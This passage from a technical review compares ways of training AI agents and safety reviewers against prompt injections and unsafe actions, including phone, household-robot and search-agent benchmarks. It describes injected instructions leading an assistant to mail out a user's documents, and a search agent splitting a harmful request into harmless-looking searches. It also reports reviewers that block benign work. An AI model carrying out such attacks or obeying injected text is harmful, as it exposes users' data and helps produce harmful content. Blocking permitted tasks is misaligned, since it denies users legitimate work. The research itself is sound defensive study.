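On HalfCheetah, a running task, the first two oracles led to costs of 235 and 297 against a budget of 20. The claim that exact values do not fix the method therefore holds up, but the claim that weighting steps fails is too broad. The learned value kept seven tasks within budget, though sometimes by giving up most of the reward (on HalfCheetah, 544 against 2,596 for imitating everything). Oracle weights that distinguished between actions did much better than the two based only on states, as expected from the corridor argument. Haroon and Fleming limit the claim themselves, since they had predicted in writing that no setting of the weights' sharpness or upper limit would bring any of three difficult navigation tasks within budget, but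 two settings did so on one of them, PointGoal1.

Contrastive preference learning is closer to DPO, since it also trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. Using the same short clips, it stayed within budget on four of fifteen tasks, while imitating only the safe segments of runs did so on two. But when Haroon and Fleming retrained it on whole runs that had passed their selection, it stayed within budget in all 27 runs on three of the four tasks where they tried it. The mixture of safe and unsafe behaviour in the original data was probably a large part of the problem.

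Proposition 4 does not carry over directly to language agents, for two reasons. First, a language agent's context contains everything it has done, so it can learn that a run which has been safe so far is probably the expert's. If the corridor agent could see its past actions, plain cloning would reproduce the logged 22%, and a ratio of 20 would give about 92% whether the run lasted ten steps or a thousand. Haroon and Fleming state that their proof relies on states without action history. Second, cloning only divides probability among logged actions according to their weights, while DPO directly lowers the unsafe action's probability and sets no upper limit on the ratio between the safe and unsafe actions. At DPO's optimum, a reward gap of 1 with $\beta=0.1$ corresponds to a ratio of $e^{10}$, or about 22,000.

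Two of the warnings still apply. One concerns length. The corridor is dangerous at every step, whereas a language agent's task may have only one or two pivotal steps, so the length that matters is the number of pivotal steps. If an agent handles each pivotal step safely 95% of the time, independently, it will finish a task with one such step safely 95% of the time and a task with ten only 60% of the time. Good results on short tests are therefore weak evidence of safety on long tasks with repeated injections. The other warning concerns avoidance that takes several steps, such as noticing the instruction in the notes, not creating the archive and telling the user. Weighting one of those steps, or training on a pair that contains only one, may teach only part of the behaviour.

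## Tests of complete systems that weight steps explicitly

All the systems in this section use weights to train a reviewer, a second model that reads each action an agent proposes and decides whether it may go ahead. The agent itself does not change. In the folder example, the assistant would still try to mail the documents to the outside address, and the reviewer would have to catch the e-mail before it left. (SafeBranch, a method that belongs to the next section, trains the acting agent instead.)

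### A reviewer for phone agents

*SafeMobile* (Liang, Fang and colleagues, 2025) describes SafeTrajGuard, a reviewer for agents that operate Android phones, and its training method, SafeTrajDPO. The paper uses the term "key action" for a pivotal step and defines it loosely as a turning point in the task, such as confirming a setting or submitting an account form. But in the training data each trajectory has exactly one key action, which is the risky action if the trajectory is unsafe and the last action, which completes the task, if it is safe. The pivotal step is therefore fixed when the data is built, so no search for it is needed.

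They build a training pair as follows:

1. They take a screen from RICO, a collection of more than 66,000 screens from 9,300 Android apps, and convert it into a structured text description of its buttons, fields and layout.
2. They pick a risky action from one of 12 categories, such as leaking sensitive data, resetting the system or installing malware.
3. GPT-4o writes a task and a full trajectory on that screen that includes the risky action.
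4. The safe trajectory comes from RICO's recordings of app use and starts from the same screen.

This produced 4,000 pairs. A later passage in the paper describes the fourth step differently, with GPT-4o-mini and Claude writing both trajectories. If instead one side of every pair is a recording and the other is written by GPT-4o, a model can learn to tell them apart by style without learning anything about risk.

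The two trajectories share a screen, but GPT-4o invents its own task for the unsafe one, so this is a looser match than a branch pair. The loss also leaves the task out. It scores each trajectory from the screen and the earlier actions alone:

$$\Psi(\tau)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}w_t\,\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid x_{\text{screen}},a_{<t}),\qquad \mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\Psi(\tau^+)-\Psi(\tau^-)]\big).$$

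Here $\tau^+$ is the safe trajectory and $\tau^-$ the unsafe one. The weight $w_t$ is 1 for ordinary actions, larger for key actions, and larger still for key actions that are unsafe. Liang and colleagues don't give values for the two larger weights, so the paper alone is not enough to reproduce the method.

This is the weighted loss from the theory section without its reference policy. As a result, putting a heavier weight on an unsafe action can weaken the training signal on it. Suppose both trajectories have five actions, and the untrained model gives each action a log-probability of −10. With $\beta=0.1$ and equal weights, both trajectories score −50 and every action has a coefficient of 0.05. If the safe key action instead has a weight of 5 and the unsafe one a weight of 10, the scores become −90 and −140. The loss is then near zero before training begins, as if the model had almost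 learned the pair, and the unsafe action's coefficient drops to 0.007, about a seventh of its value with equal weights. With a reference policy, the two trajectories in every pair would start with equal scores, and the same weight would raise the coefficient to 0.5. The code may differ from the printed formula, since Liang and colleagues also describe their training as following DPO, which has a reference policy.

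They also add a second, less visible weight by extracting short fragments around the key actions and training on them as extra examples. A key action that appears in one full trajectory and two fragments counts about three times, in addition to the weighting from $w_t$. They do not report how many fragments they used.

While the phone agent is running, SafeTrajGuard receives the task, the current screen as text, the proposed action and the two previous steps. It is prompted to act as a strict safety inspector and answer "safe" or "unsafe", but to let the action through if it is unsure. The loss, however, trains the model to write action sequences. Liang and colleagues do not explain how a preference between two sequences turns into a verdict on an action that another model proposes.

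### What the phone tests measured

The main test uses MobileSafetyBench, a set of 80 high-risk phone tasks that experts compiled. The tasks cover text messaging, web navigation, finance, utilities, social media and device management. Liang and colleagues ran it with AppAgent, a phone agent built on a single model. GPT-4 scored each finished run from 0 to 100, and a score below 50 counted as a successful attack. People also judged whether each attack had succeeded.

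The reviewer was compared with three defences that need no training. Scot makes the agent reason about safety before it acts, Self-Reminder prompts it to reflect on its own behaviour, and SmoothLLM alters the input in several ways and combines the results. The figures in this table are percentages.

| Defence | Attack success, automated | Attack success, human | Task completion |
|---|---|---|---|
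| None | 86.1 | 72.2 | 77.8 |
| Scot | 55.6 | 47.2 | 72.2 |
| Self-Reminder | 52.7 | 41.7 | 61.1 |
| SmoothLLM | 80.5 | 69.4 | 69.4 |
| SafeTrajGuard | 16.7 | 8.4 | 77.8 |

SafeTrajGuard has by far the lowest attack success rate and is the only defence that doesn't reduce task completion. But the comparison is somewhat uneven, because the other three defences only change what the acting model reads, while SafeTrajGuard is a separate model that can block actions. It would be fairer to compare it with another trained reviewer, which the test doesn't include.

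The last row also conflicts with another table in the paper, which breaks the same test down by category and swaps the two attack rates, giving 8.4% automated and 16.7% human. That table's averages match its category rows, but three other tables give the order shown here. The reviewer clearly helped in either case. The discrepancy matters more for the ablation below, where the differences are small.

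The test appears to have been small, with six tasks per category and 36 in all, because every category's attack rate in the breakdown is a multiple of one sixth. The other figures are consistent with this: 86.1% is 31 out of 36, 77.8% is 28 and 16.7% is 6. A fall from 31 successful attacks to 6, or to 3, is far too large to be chance. But a 95% confidence interval around 28 out of 36 runs from about 62% to 88%, so the identical completion rates before and after don't rule out a moderate loss. The paper's introduction allows for changes of up to 5.6%, which would be two tasks.

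Two further tests support the safety result. With other models inside AppAgent (Gemini 2.5, Claude 3 and DeepSeek), the automated attack rate fell from 39–56% to 14–19%. Liang and colleagues also enlarged three of the six categories fivefold. Language models wrote 80% of the new tasks, and experts checked them. On this larger set, the automated attack rate fell from 71.1% to 3.3% for AppAgent, and from 87.9% to 2.2% for Mobile-Agent-v2, in which several models share the work. They report no task completion rates for the larger set, so only the smaller set provides evidence that the agents still complete legitimate tasks.

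The ablation takes the reviewer apart:

| Reviewer | Attack success, automated | Attack success, human | Task completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.1 | 72.2 | 77.8 |
| Untrained Llama 3 8B | 25.9 | 22.2 | 25.1 |
| The same with the inspector prompt | 36.1 | 30.5 | 72.2 |
| Trained on single actions, sees one step | 22.2 | 19.4 | 77.8 |
| Full SafeTrajGuard | 16.7 | 8.3 | 77.8 |

Most of the benefit comes from having a reviewer at all. An untrained Llama reviewer with a suitable prompt cuts the automated attack rate by 50 points and lowers task completion by only 5.6 points. Training on pairs of single actions cuts the attack rate by another 14 points and restores task completion to its original level. This version has no meaningful step weights because each example contains only one step.

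The full system then gains 5.5 points on the automated measure (two tasks out of 36) and 11.1 on the human one (four tasks). If the two rates are in the wrong order, the gains are five tasks and one. Unlike the version in the row above, the full system trains on whole trajectories as well as single actions, with step weights and oversampling, and its reviewer sees the two previous steps when it gives a verdict. Any of these changes could account for a few tasks. The extra history is a strong candidate, since a reviewer that can see the agent opening a payment page will understand the next tap better. No version keeps the trajectories and the history but sets all the weights to 1.

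Liang and colleagues also varied the number of training pairs and report that the automated attack rate fell from 86.1% with no pairs to 18.2% with 3,000. This overstates the effect of training, because 86.1% is the rate with no reviewer. With an untrained reviewer and the prompt as the baseline, the fall would have been from 36.1%.

### Three labelled moments and a schedule of scores

SafeTrajDPO treats a trajectory as having one moment that matters. In the folder example, that leaves open what to do when the assistant packs the documents into an archive at step four and mails the archive at step eight. *StepSafe*, from October 2026, handles such cases by labelling three moments in every unsafe trajectory:

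- The signal, $s$, is the first step at which the danger is visible from what has happened so far.
- The boundary, $b$, is the step that breaks the rules.
- The last preventable step, $h$, is the latest point at which intervening still averts the harm.

Here the signal would be the archive at step four, and the e-mail at step eight would be both the boundary and the last preventable step. GPT-5.6 Luna proposed the labels, and a second model checked them without access to the first model's reasoning.

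The reviewer can let an action continue, ask for clarification or stop it. During training it receives a score that depends on the stage:

| Stage | Continue | Ask | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the signal, or anywhere in a safe trajectory | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| From the signal until just before the boundary | −1 | +1 | +0.5 |
| At the boundary, if harm can still be prevented later | −1 | 0 | +1 |
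| After the boundary, before the last preventable step | −1 | −0.5 | +1 |
| At the last preventable step | −1 | −1 | +1 |

When the archive appears, asking the user about it scores highest, and stopping the assistant scores half as much. When the e-mail comes up, only stopping the assistant earns a positive score. A reviewer that stops the assistant too early, while it is sorting invoices at step two, gets −1.

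Training replays each recorded trajectory eight times. If the reviewer chooses "continue", it moves to the next recorded action, while "ask" or "stop" ends the replay. The agent's actions are the same in every replay, so the reviewer sees the same situation each time it reaches a given step.

### Why routine steps crowd out the dangerous one

*StepSafe* uses a reinforcement learning method called stage-aligned policy optimisation (SAPO), a variant of GRPO. Two of its changes to GRPO deal with the fact that most steps are harmless. Suppose the assistant e-mails the folder at step eight without archiving it first. All eight replays correctly continue through the first seven steps, then two stop the e-mail and six let it through. Of the 64 decisions, 58 score +1 and six score −1.

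Ordinary GRPO with a score for each step, which the paper calls step-level GRPO, compares every decision with the average of all 64. A correct stop at step eight gets an advantage of +0.32, the same as each of the 56 routine decisions to continue. About 97% of the upward push therefore goes to "continue", which the reviewer was already choosing every time, and only about 3% goes to the two correct stops that it should imitate. The six misses each get a strong penalty of −3.1.

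SAPO compares a decision only with the other decisions at the same step. If $\sigma_i$ is the score of decision $i$ and $n$ replays reached that step, the advantage is

$$A_i=\sigma_i-\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{k\neq i}\sigma_k.$$

All the scores are equal on the seven routine steps, so every advantage is zero. On the e-mail, each of the two stops gets an advantage of +1.71 and each of the six misses gets −0.57.

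SAPO also weights the decisions, giving half of the total weight to those at steps labelled for continuing and half to those at steps labelled for intervening. It splits each class's weight equally among the runs in that class, then splits each run's share equally among its decisions in the class. In the example, a routine decision gets $0.5/56\approx0.009$ and a decision about the e-mail gets $0.5/8\approx0.063$, whereas a plain average would give every decision $1/64\approx0.016$. The balancing raises the e-mail's share of the weight from 12.5% to 50%.

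A decision's class comes from the step's label, regardless of what the reviewer decided. The weights therefore depend only on the situation, which is the condition the theory section gave for keeping a link to a well-defined goal. *StepSafe* includes a matching result for its own loss. Under idealised conditions, training maximises the expected score averaged over the visited steps, with half the weight on each class.

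Comparing decisions within a step partly solves the same problem as weighting the classes. Before reinforcement learning began, all eight sampled decisions were right on 54.8% of the training steps and all eight were wrong on 5.0%. When all eight decisions get the same score, every advantage is zero, so the class weight has no effect. Many routine steps would therefore drop out even without the weights, which means the weights have less imbalance to correct than the raw class counts suggest.

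The first training signal also excludes unanimous mistakes, so a second signal covers them. The model recomputes the probability of each word in its output with the correct label and an explanation added to its context, and training reinforces the words that this information makes more likely. On safe steps, the information includes rules that the model wrote about its earlier false alarms.

### Results for the timed reviewer

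The evaluation covers 4,033 recorded trajectories from five benchmarks, including AgentHarm. An attack counts as successful if the reviewer raises no alarm by the last preventable step. Performance on safe trajectories is the share on which the reviewer never raises an alarm. Youden's index, $J$, is the percentage of unsafe trajectories the reviewer flags plus the percentage of safe ones it does not flag, minus 100. A reviewer that flags every trajectory, or none, scores zero.

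| Reviewer | Safe runs left alone | Attack success | $J$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 64.1 | 33.3 | 28.5 |
| *StepGuard*, 4B | 78.5 | 32.7 | 46.2 |
| *StepSafe*, 4B | 80.0 | 27.6 | 53.0 |
| *StepSafe*, 8B | 74.8 | 21.7 | 54.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, prompt only | 88.5 | 22.2 | 64.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, prompt only | 82.5 | 18.0 | 66.6 |

The 4B reviewer does better than the best earlier open model in both respects, and the result held across three training runs, with an average $J$ of 52.9 and a standard deviation of 0.8. Larger commercial models do better still with only a prompt, so the trained reviewer's main advantage is that it is small and open.

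Timing improved along with detection. On 1,260 unsafe trajectories with at least one agent action before the harm, the 8B version first intervened at the last preventable step 29.3% of the time, compared with 22.1% for the next-best open reviewer.

These tests all use recorded runs. A safe run counts as a success if there was no alarm, but no agent had to finish a task under supervision, and *StepSafe* lists this among its limitations. The timing figures also depend on labels from language models, whereas $J$ uses the benchmarks' own labels.

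### Evidence on the balancing

The most direct comparison trains the same untrained 4B model with different versions of reinforcement learning:

| Method | Attack success | Safe runs left alone | $J$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, one score per run | 31.5 | 73.4 | 39.6 |
| GRPO, one score per step | 34.8 | 74.3 | 34.8 |
| GiGPO | 38.3 | 79.7 | 38.8 |
| SAPO, right-or-wrong score | 27.8 | 70.3 | 41.0 |
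| SAPO, full schedule | 26.4 | 70.1 | 41.2 |

GiGPO, an existing method, compares decisions made in the same situation but credits each one with everything that happened afterwards. SAPO with the full schedule has 8.4 points less attack success than step-level GRPO, but it also leaves 4.2 points fewer safe runs alone. Giving more weight to dangerous steps should produce this pattern, because it should increase interventions in both unsafe and safe runs. But SAPO also changes which decisions are compared with each other and drops the division by the standard deviation, and no experiment removes only the class weights, so the table can't isolate their effect. SAPO's overall gain in $J$ over GRPO with one score per run is only 1.6 points, about twice the standard deviation between runs of the finished 4B reviewer.

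The last two rows differ only in the scores. The schedule hardly changes $J$, but with it the reviewer stopped 71.7% of unsafe trajectories, up from 62.9% with a simple right-or-wrong score. Its first stop fell exactly on the boundary in 30.7% of cases, up from 26.5%.

Another experiment in *StepSafe* comes close to testing a step weight, although the paper presents it as a way to tune caution. The researchers raised the score for correctly continuing before the signal from 1 to 1.25 and changed nothing else. SAPO uses only differences between scores, and every other verdict at those steps scores −1, so the gap widens from 2 to 2.25. Apart from clipping, this is equivalent to multiplying the weight of routine steps by 1.125. The share of safe runs left alone rose from 80.0% to 84.3%, and attack success rose from 27.6% to 32.4%. Both changes are several times the spread between training runs,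 so the balance between routine and dangerous steps seems to matter in this system. $J$ fell to 48.3, which suggests that equal weights were the better choice. However, this is only one alternative setting, and such a large response to a small change is a reason to repeat the experiment.

Ordinary imitation training gives mixed evidence for balancing the verdict classes. When the researchers trained the 4B model to copy the correct verdict on all 22,000 labelled steps, most of which are "continue", 67.1% of attacks succeeded. Keeping every "ask" and "stop" step but only a sample of the "continue" steps cut attack success to 38.7%, but also lowered the share of safe runs left alone by 7.1 points. A third training set of 2,402 selected steps did better than the second on both measures, with 35.4% attack success and 81.8% of safe runs left alone, even though 80% of its targets were "continue".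 The choice of examples evidently mattered at least as much as the ratio between the classes.

### A cleaner test of class weights

*StepGuard*, from August 2026, includes the comparison that the other two systems lack, but for a different kind of weight. It weights whole training examples by whether the correct answer is "safe" or "unsafe", and does not distinguish between steps within a trajectory. Its training examples are half safe and half unsafe, so the weights mostly correct for a reviewer that is better at one class than the other, rather than for one class being rare.

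After each batch, training computes the gap $\Delta$ between the reviewer's accuracy on safe and on unsafe examples. Leaving aside a target value for the gap and a small tolerance, the weights are

$$\omega_{\text{safe}}=1+\lambda\max(-\Delta,0),\qquad \omega_{\text{unsafe}}=1+\lambda\max(\Delta,0),$$

with $\lambda=2$. If the reviewer gets 75% of the safe examples right and 88% of the unsafe ones, safe examples get a weight of 1.26 and unsafe ones stay at 1. As the gap closes, the weights return to 1. A separate factor corrects for any difference in the number of examples per class.

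Four versions of the reinforcement learning start from the same reviewer, which imitation training had left too suspicious:

| Training | Accuracy on safe | Accuracy on unsafe | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 69.3 | 91.1 | 79.7 |
| Plain GRPO | 75.3 | 88.3 | 81.5 |
| GRPO with more safe examples (70:30) | 84.5 | 76.2 | 81.4 |
| GRPO with fixed weights (1.5 safe, 0.5 unsafe) | 85.4 | 77.5 | 81.8 |
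| GRPO with adaptive weights | 78.4 | 86.4 | 82.2 |

Overall accuracy is almost the same across the versions. The weights mainly affect which mistakes the reviewer makes, and the fixed weights overcorrected, turning a suspicious reviewer into a lax one. SafeTrajDPO could have the same problem, because it combines a fixed weight of unknown size with an unknown amount of oversampling.

The shift matters more when the reviewer guards a working agent. The researchers tested two versions of the reviewer, plain GRPO and GRPO with adaptive weights, with the same agent, built on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, in two simulated environments that contain prompt injections. AgentDojo's tasks include e-mail, banking and travel booking, while AgentDyn's are longer and less predictable. All figures are percentages.

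| Reviewer | AgentDojo attack success | AgentDojo task completion | AgentDyn attack success | AgentDyn task completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.1 | 89.7 | 21.2 | 73.3 |
| Plain GRPO | 0.9 | 85.3 | 9.0 | 60.0 |
| Adaptive weights | 1.2 | 90.7 | 9.3 | 66.7 |

With plain GRPO, the reviewer lowered the agent's task completion on AgentDyn by 13.3 points. The adaptive weights recovered half of that loss and all of the smaller loss on AgentDojo, while attack success rose by 0.3 points in each environment. Because the two trained versions share their data, starting point and settings, this is good evidence that the weights made the difference. However, the AgentDyn percentages are consistent with a set of 60 tasks, which would make the gain there about four tasks, and the researchers repeated the evaluation but not the training.

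Results on 100 hand-labelled trajectories are consistent with this. Accuracy rose from 68% to 76% on the safe trajectories and from 82% to 88% on the unsafe ones, a total of seven more correct verdicts.

The benefit did not extend to openly harmful requests. On AgentHarm, the finished reviewer lowered the agent's score on malicious tasks from 22.8 to 3.4, but completion of the benign tasks fell from 70.9% to 52.8%. One likely reason is that the reviewer still flags sensitive tools when their use is harmless, which accounted for 43.6% of its 307 false alarms on the recorded benchmarks.

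### Isolating the step weight

Adding SafeTrajGuard as a reviewer blocked most attacks on a small set of tasks, with no visible loss of ordinary work, which is reasonably good evidence for someone who wants to protect a phone agent. To learn whether the weights help, someone designing a loss would need to train the reviewer twice on the same pairs, once with $w_t=1$ throughout and once with the heavier weights, keeping the prompt, the history and the oversampling the same. A third version with oversampling but no weights would show whether the explicit weight adds anything to repeating the important fragments.

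Such an experiment would need far more than 36 tasks. The last step of SafeTrajGuard's ablation lowered the automated attack rate from 22.2% to 16.7%. A test would need nearly 800 independent tasks for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size at the usual 5% significance level. Running both versions on the same tasks would reduce that number. Scoring verdicts on recorded actions would make a large test easier to run, but it would not show what the agent does after a block.

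Even a clear result for reviewers might not carry over to agents. A reviewer only has to recognise that mailing the folder is wrong, but an agent also has to choose a better action.

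## Matched comparisons: whole trajectories against pairs at the pivotal step

A trainer who wants the agent itself to choose better can give the pivotal step a weight of 1 and every other step a weight of 0. A branch pair does this, and both of its actions start from the same point in the same trajectory. The loss is then ordinary DPO with the whole history as the prompt, so routine steps cannot obscure the pivotal step's effect on the loss.

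Compared with trajectory-level DPO, a branch pair therefore both concentrates the training signal on one step and holds the context fixed. A trainer could make either change without the other, which matters when interpreting the experiments below.

### How SafeBranch builds its pairs

Branch pairs rarely turn up by themselves. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to training models after pretraining, advises developers of web agents to look for two attempts that reached the same page and then diverged, where a checker passed one action and failed the other. This works when many attempts happen to reach the same page. Lee, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *SafeBranch*, create the second branch deliberately by rewinding a simulator. Their agent, built on Qwen3-VL-32B, plans household tasks for a robot, and they make each pair as follows:

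1. The agent attempts a task one action at a time. The simulator checks each proposed action against conditions written for that task, such as "the fan is off", and checks the final state for leftover hazards such as a running tap.
2. When a check fails, GPT-4o acts as a critic. It looks at the scene and the history, works out which step caused the problem, and writes a short piece of feedback.
3. The simulator returns to the state just before that step.
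4. The agent chooses again, this time with the feedback in its prompt.
5. The trainer deletes the feedback from the record, so that the old and new actions answer the same prompt.
6. An LLM judge keeps the pair only if the new action makes sense without the feedback, can be carried out, preserves progress on the task and removes the hazard.

One of their recorded runs shows both kinds of check. The task is to clean a dusty electric fan with a wet paper towel. The agent turns on the tap, soaks the towel and proposes to wipe the fan while the fan is still running. The proposal fails the check, the critic tells the agent to turn the fan off first, and it does. The agent then wipes the fan and declares the task finished with the tap still on. The critic asks for one more action, and the agent turns off the tap. The run yields two pairs: turning off the fan against wiping it while it runs, and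 turning off the tap against declaring the task finished.

Lee and colleagues recorded 853 failed checks across 608 attempts, 268 before an action and 585 at the end of a task. These failures yielded 753 pairs, of which 633 remained after duplicate removal, screening by the judge and the researchers' own review. They trained on the 475 pairs that came from training tasks. In a human review of 100 pairs, the verdicts matched the judge's 93% of the time.

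Before applying DPO, which they call BranchPO in this setting, they briefly train the agent to imitate the safe actions. Deleting the feedback was essential. When they left it in the training prompts and tested the agent without it, the rate of safe task completion fell from 28.1% to 13.8%. In one case, the agent justified an action by citing guidance that its prompt no longer contained.

A single pair can only partly cover a hazard that builds up over several steps. In 390 of 743 candidate pairs, the action was unsafe because of something that had happened earlier. After rewinding, the agent avoided the same hazard in 255 of those cases, or about two-thirds.

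### A peach on a dirty plate

Lee and colleagues illustrate the different kinds of training with a task in which the agent must move a peach from the fridge to a dirty plate. To do this safely, it must wipe the plate before putting the peach on it, and close the fridge afterwards.

An agent trained only to imitate safe actions wiped the plate, placed the peach and closed the fridge, but then kept trying to place the peach again and never declared the task finished. An agent trained with trajectory-level DPO put the peach on the dirty plate and stopped, leaving the fridge open. The agent trained on branch pairs wiped the plate, placed the peach, closed the fridge and finished.

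The trajectory-level failure fits the theory, because the loss can fall without the model learning to wipe the plate. A branch pair compares wiping with not wiping when the plate is in front of the agent. The imitation failure is harder to explain, because imitating the right actions should also teach the agent when to stop. A single looping run is also little evidence of how often this happens.

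Lee and colleagues also write that trajectory-level DPO often makes the agent safe by making it avoid progress. Their main results do not support this, because the agent trained this way completed as many tasks as the untrained agent, and none of them safely.

### The matched test on IS-Bench

The main test uses *IS-Bench* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a set of 161 simulated household tasks. Its measures include the safe success rate. The simulator checks some safety conditions during the run, because the final state can look safe even if the agent put an apple on a dirty plate and wiped the plate afterwards.

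Lee and colleagues found safety conditions in 110 of the tasks and kept 32 of these for evaluation. They trained the same model on similar amounts of data drawn from the same attempts. One version of trajectory-level DPO paired safe runs with unsafe runs. The success-matched version also required both runs to complete the task, so that the model could not simply learn to tell success from failure. The counts in this table are calculated from the published rates, shown in brackets.

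| Training | Safe completions, out of 32 | All completions, out of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 (0.031) | 21 (0.656) |
| Imitation of safe actions | 7 (0.219) | 19 (0.594) |
| Trajectory-level DPO | 0 (0.000) | 21 (0.656) |
| Trajectory-level DPO, success-matched | 0 (0.000) | 19 (0.594) |
| Branch pairs, no imitation first | 8 (0.250) | 21 (0.656) |
| Branch pairs after imitation | 9 (0.281) | 19 (0.594) |

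The gap between branch pairs and trajectory-level DPO is large even for such a small test. If the two methods were equally good, a split of nine tasks to none would occur by chance about 0.4% of the time. For every method, Lee and colleagues kept the checkpoint (a version of the model saved during training) with the most safe completions on these same 32 tasks. The best checkpoint for trajectory-level DPO scored zero, so all its checkpoints did, which makes the failure more convincing.

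The same procedure weakens the comparison between branch pairs and imitation, whose scores differ by only two tasks. The score for branch pairs after imitation peaked at step 30, the first checkpoint in the researchers' table, then fell to 0.161 by step 50 and 0.034 by step 150. Imitation peaked at 0.219 and later fell to 0.094. When training stops therefore affects the score more than which of the two methods is used, and the researchers chose the stopping point by looking at the test results. They also trained each version only once.

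The apparent drop in task completion is two tasks, which could easily be chance. An agent trained on branch pairs without the imitation stage completed as many tasks as the untrained agent and had only one fewer safe completion than the full method. The imitation stage therefore cannot explain the advantage over trajectory-level DPO.

Having a GPT-4o critic check every step still worked better than training, with the same agent completing 13 of the 32 tasks safely and 21 overall. Branch pairs use the critic only during training, where the full procedure took 1,875 GPT-4o calls and 67 GPU-hours. Lee and colleagues estimate that a critic called at every step would reach that number of calls after about 235 tasks. In regular use, the trained agent therefore needs far fewer calls, but the critic's better safety record is a reason to use both methods.

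### Larger test sets and a second simulator

Lee and colleagues also built two larger test sets by altering IS-Bench tasks. One adds an unrelated object to the scene (147 tasks), and the other replaces the object that the agent has to handle with an unfamiliar one (138 tasks). The published rates of safe completion are as follows:

| Training | Object added | Target replaced |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.051 | 0.048 |
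| Imitation of safe actions | 0.347 | 0.434 |
| Trajectory-level DPO | 0.118 | 0.075 |
| Trajectory-level DPO, success-matched | 0.097 | 0.063 |
| Branch pairs after imitation | 0.355 | 0.469 |

The figures in the two columns may be swapped in some rows. The rates for branch pairs and the untrained agent match whole numbers of tasks out of 138, not 147, in the first column, and out of 147, not 138, in the second. If only those rows are affected, branch pairs did better than imitation on one set (0.469 against 0.347) and worse on the other (0.355 against 0.434).

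Pooling the two sets avoids most of this problem. Agents trained on branch pairs then complete about 41% of tasks safely, compared with 39% for imitation, 10% for trajectory-level DPO and 5% for no training. The larger sets therefore confirm that trajectory-level DPO fails, but they give little evidence that training on the unsafe half of a branch pair adds much to imitating the safe half. They also give a better estimate of the loss in overall task completion, which fell from 0.899 to 0.819 in one column and from 0.803 to 0.694 in the other, or about nine percentage points when pooled.

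These sets probably include many variants of tasks the agent had trained on. The procedure for adding objects makes two variants of each original task, so the 32 evaluation tasks could supply at most 64 of the 147.

*SafetyALFRED* (Torres-Fonseca, Deng and colleagues, 2026) is a set of kitchen tasks with hazards such as a phone in the sink. At every turn, it gives the model the correct history of actions and scores only its next action. This guarantees that the model encounters the hazard, but does not show whether it could have completed the task. Without training, Qwen3-VL-32B recognised 57.2% of the hazards when asked about them and given a written description of the scene, but removed only 19.7% when it had to act. A lack of knowledge about hazards evidently does not explain all of these failures, which is an argument for training the action itself.

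Lee and colleagues retrained their agent on 367 pairs from this benchmark. The recordings do not allow rewinding, so they added a hint about the type of hazard to the prompt, kept the answer if it matched the known correct action, and then removed the hint. Accuracy on hazards rose from 0.274 to 0.438. For property damage it rose from 0.034 to 0.428, while for spoiled food, where the method produced no training pairs, it stayed at 0.079. This shows that the recipe works in a second environment, but the test did not compare it with imitation or trajectory-level DPO, so it does not show whether branch pairs work better there.

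### What the SafeBranch comparison leaves open

The experiment shows that one complete recipe works much better than another. It can't separate the effect of concentrating on one step from the effect of sharing a context. Two more versions of the training would help:

| | Two separately recorded runs | Two runs from the same point |
|---|---|---|
| All steps count equally | Tested: trajectory-level DPO | Not tested |
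| Only the pivotal step counts | Not tested | Tested: branch pairs |

In the lower-left cell, the trainer would keep the separately recorded runs but put all the weight on the pivotal step of each. If that did nearly as well as branch pairs, labelling the step would be enough and nobody would need to rewind the environment. In the upper-right cell, the agent would continue from both actions to the end of the task, and every later step would count. Lee and colleagues also did not test intermediate weights, such as the weight of 5 in the theory section, so their results do not show that explicit step weights fail.

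The pairs also differ in where the safe behaviour comes from. In branch pairs, it comes from an agent that has just read GPT-4o's advice. Trajectory pairs use the agent's own safe runs, and an agent that completes only one task in 32 safely produces few good ones. The 39% for imitation suggests that the actions repaired with GPT-4o's advice account for most of the gain. A fairer test would give trajectory-level DPO complete runs that contain the same repairs.

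The loss also affects the outcome, so good pairs are not sufficient by themselves. Lee and colleagues trained on the same branch pairs with APO-zero, another method for learning from preferences, and got a safe completion rate of 0.219 without the imitation stage but only 0.125 with it.

None of these tests involves refusal. The robot's user asks for nothing harmful, and the right response is to finish the task safely, as with the injected line in the meeting notes. *BLINDSPOT* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use tools, has branches in which refusal can be the right outcome. In one example, a user asks the agent to send a confidential report to a consultant and claims that management has approved it, but the system has no record of approval. The two branches are identical up to the agent's decision, where one shares the file and the other asks for authorisation. Such pairs could also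 be used for training, but *BLINDSPOT* uses them for evaluation.

### COMPASS: finding where a search agent goes wrong

*COMPASS* (Shen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to agents that answer questions by searching a collection of documents. A model that would refuse a harmful question in chat may split it into harmless-looking searches and assemble the results into a harmful answer. The pivotal step is harder to find than in a kitchen task because no single search has to be obviously wrong.

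They look for it with Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible action sequences and explores the promising branches more often, here those likely to end in a harmful answer. A second model, DeepSeek-V3.2, scores intermediate actions for how well they disguise and advance the harmful request, so the search doesn't have to play every branch to the end. It also scores the final answers.

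When an attack succeeds, the COMPASS trainer selects the first step whose risk score reaches 0.7, the step after it and the final answer. When an attack fails, it selects only the first high-scoring step. The agent's original model then writes a safer alternative for each selected step, and DPO compares the two actions in the same context. COMPASS therefore uses branch pairs, but it can take up to three from one trajectory, which gives some weight to recovery after the first mistake.

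In one example, the user asks for a statement that homeless people are lazy. The agent proposes to search for common stereotypes about homelessness, and the safer alternative is to search for its causes. The rejected search would be reasonable for a student writing about prejudice, so the pair makes sense only with the original request. If the model learns to avoid the search regardless of who asks, it will become worse at legitimate work.

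Shen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 harmful questions and 8,000 ordinary ones, starting with an imitation stage. They then measured how often it gave harmful answers on three sets of harmful questions, and how often its answers exactly matched the reference on three sets of factual questions. The table gives both rates as percentages, each averaged over its three sets.

| Agent | Harmful answers | Exact factual answers |
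|---|---|---|
| Untrained search agent | 52.1 | 28.4 |
| Imitation of safe actions | 12.7 | 25.5 |
| DPO on the final step only | 26.3 | 30.4 |
| COMPASS | 18.0 | 35.3 |

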